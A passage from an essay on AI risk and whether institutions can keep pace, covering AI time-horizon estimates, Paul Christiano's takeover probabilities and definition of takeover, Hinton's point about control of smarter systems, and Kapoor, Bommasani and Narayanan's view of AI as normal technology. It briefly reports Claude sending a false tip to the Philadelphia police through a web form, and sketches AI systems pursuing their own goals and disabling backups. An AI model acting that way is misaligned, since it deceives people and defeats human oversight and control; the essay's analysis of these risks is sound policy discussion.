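It is less clear what the doublings mean, but an 1,800-fold increase in time horizon would not make AI 1,800 times as dangerous. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as those taking 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with figures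 from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as the tasks AI could handle in real work at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as at Google. OpenAI's internal figure also grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

Laws don't have to keep pace with every doubling, either. A duty to report serious incidents applies to a stronger model as well as a weaker one. The Montreal Protocol lets its members tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without ratifying a new treaty, and these changes normally take effect within about six months. At the current rate, AI time horizons would grow about threefold in that time, rather than 120-fold. Companies can act faster still. By the time Anthropic disclosed the false tip, it had already cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. But a company can reverse such a decision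 just as quickly, and its competitors don't have to follow.

The comparison suggests that people will do badly if they wait for harm before writing rules. They can start earlier by foreseeing the harm, as the chemists did with ozone, but someone has to act on the warning.

### Three years, or the pace of institutions

Some people who warn about AI think very little time is left. Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI on human feedback and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems would pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as an individual trying to stop the US military.

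Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 10% in the next year (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*) and near 50% over three years if AI companies take no proactive steps (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*). A constant risk of 10% a year would give only 27% over three years. If both figures rest on the same assumptions, he expects the risk to average about 25% a year in the second and third years. These are one expert's judgements, not measurements, but they show that he expects the danger to grow faster than the defences.

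Even so, Christiano doesn't treat people as helpless. *Paul Christiano*, an interview (Patel, 2026), describes his proposal that AI companies pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligent system while it was still improving, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw it going wrong. He thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence. This claim is about level three, since he expects people to see the danger and try sensible measures that may not be enough.

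Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who spoke at the same event, pointed out that nature offers few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. But humans have institutions, which are rare in nature. Company boards oversee engineers who know far more than they do, and courts rule on evidence that judges could not have produced. Boards and courts do this partly by having other experts check the first ones. If only another AI could check a superintelligent AI, this method would depend on the second AI being trustworthy.

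Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect institutions to matter much more. Narayanan and Kapoor had already criticised the tendency to treat AI as "akin to a separate species" in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), all three accept that AI will transform society and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly, but they expect the speed of human and organisational change to determine how fast that transformation happens. Even if AI finds new drugs very quickly, for example, patients still have to wait for clinical trials.

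They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This fits Naam's figures from inside the companies. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too, and AI systems that still fail at open-ended research have apparently already sped up research at Anthropic.

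The two sides disagree mainly about whether a dangerous AI would have to wait for people to adopt it. A hospital has to approve an AI before it can treat patients, so slow institutions delay any harm it could do there. The Philadelphia police never adopted Claude, yet it reached them through an ordinary web form. Kapoor and colleagues are probably right about the pace if most of the danger comes from AI that people have chosen to rely on, but if it comes from AI that can act through systems already connected to the internet, slow institutions mainly delay the defenders.

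Besides counting on slowness, Kapoor and colleagues want a wide range of defences, of which making AI pursue the right goals is only one. They say the most neglected is resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For instance, a hospital might keep a way to work without its computers, and a bank might phone a customer on a known number before making a large transfer. Such measures work even if nobody recognises that an AI is causing the harm, much as narrow holes protect weta from rats. They would help much less in the takeover that Christiano describes, because the AI systems could find and disable the backups.
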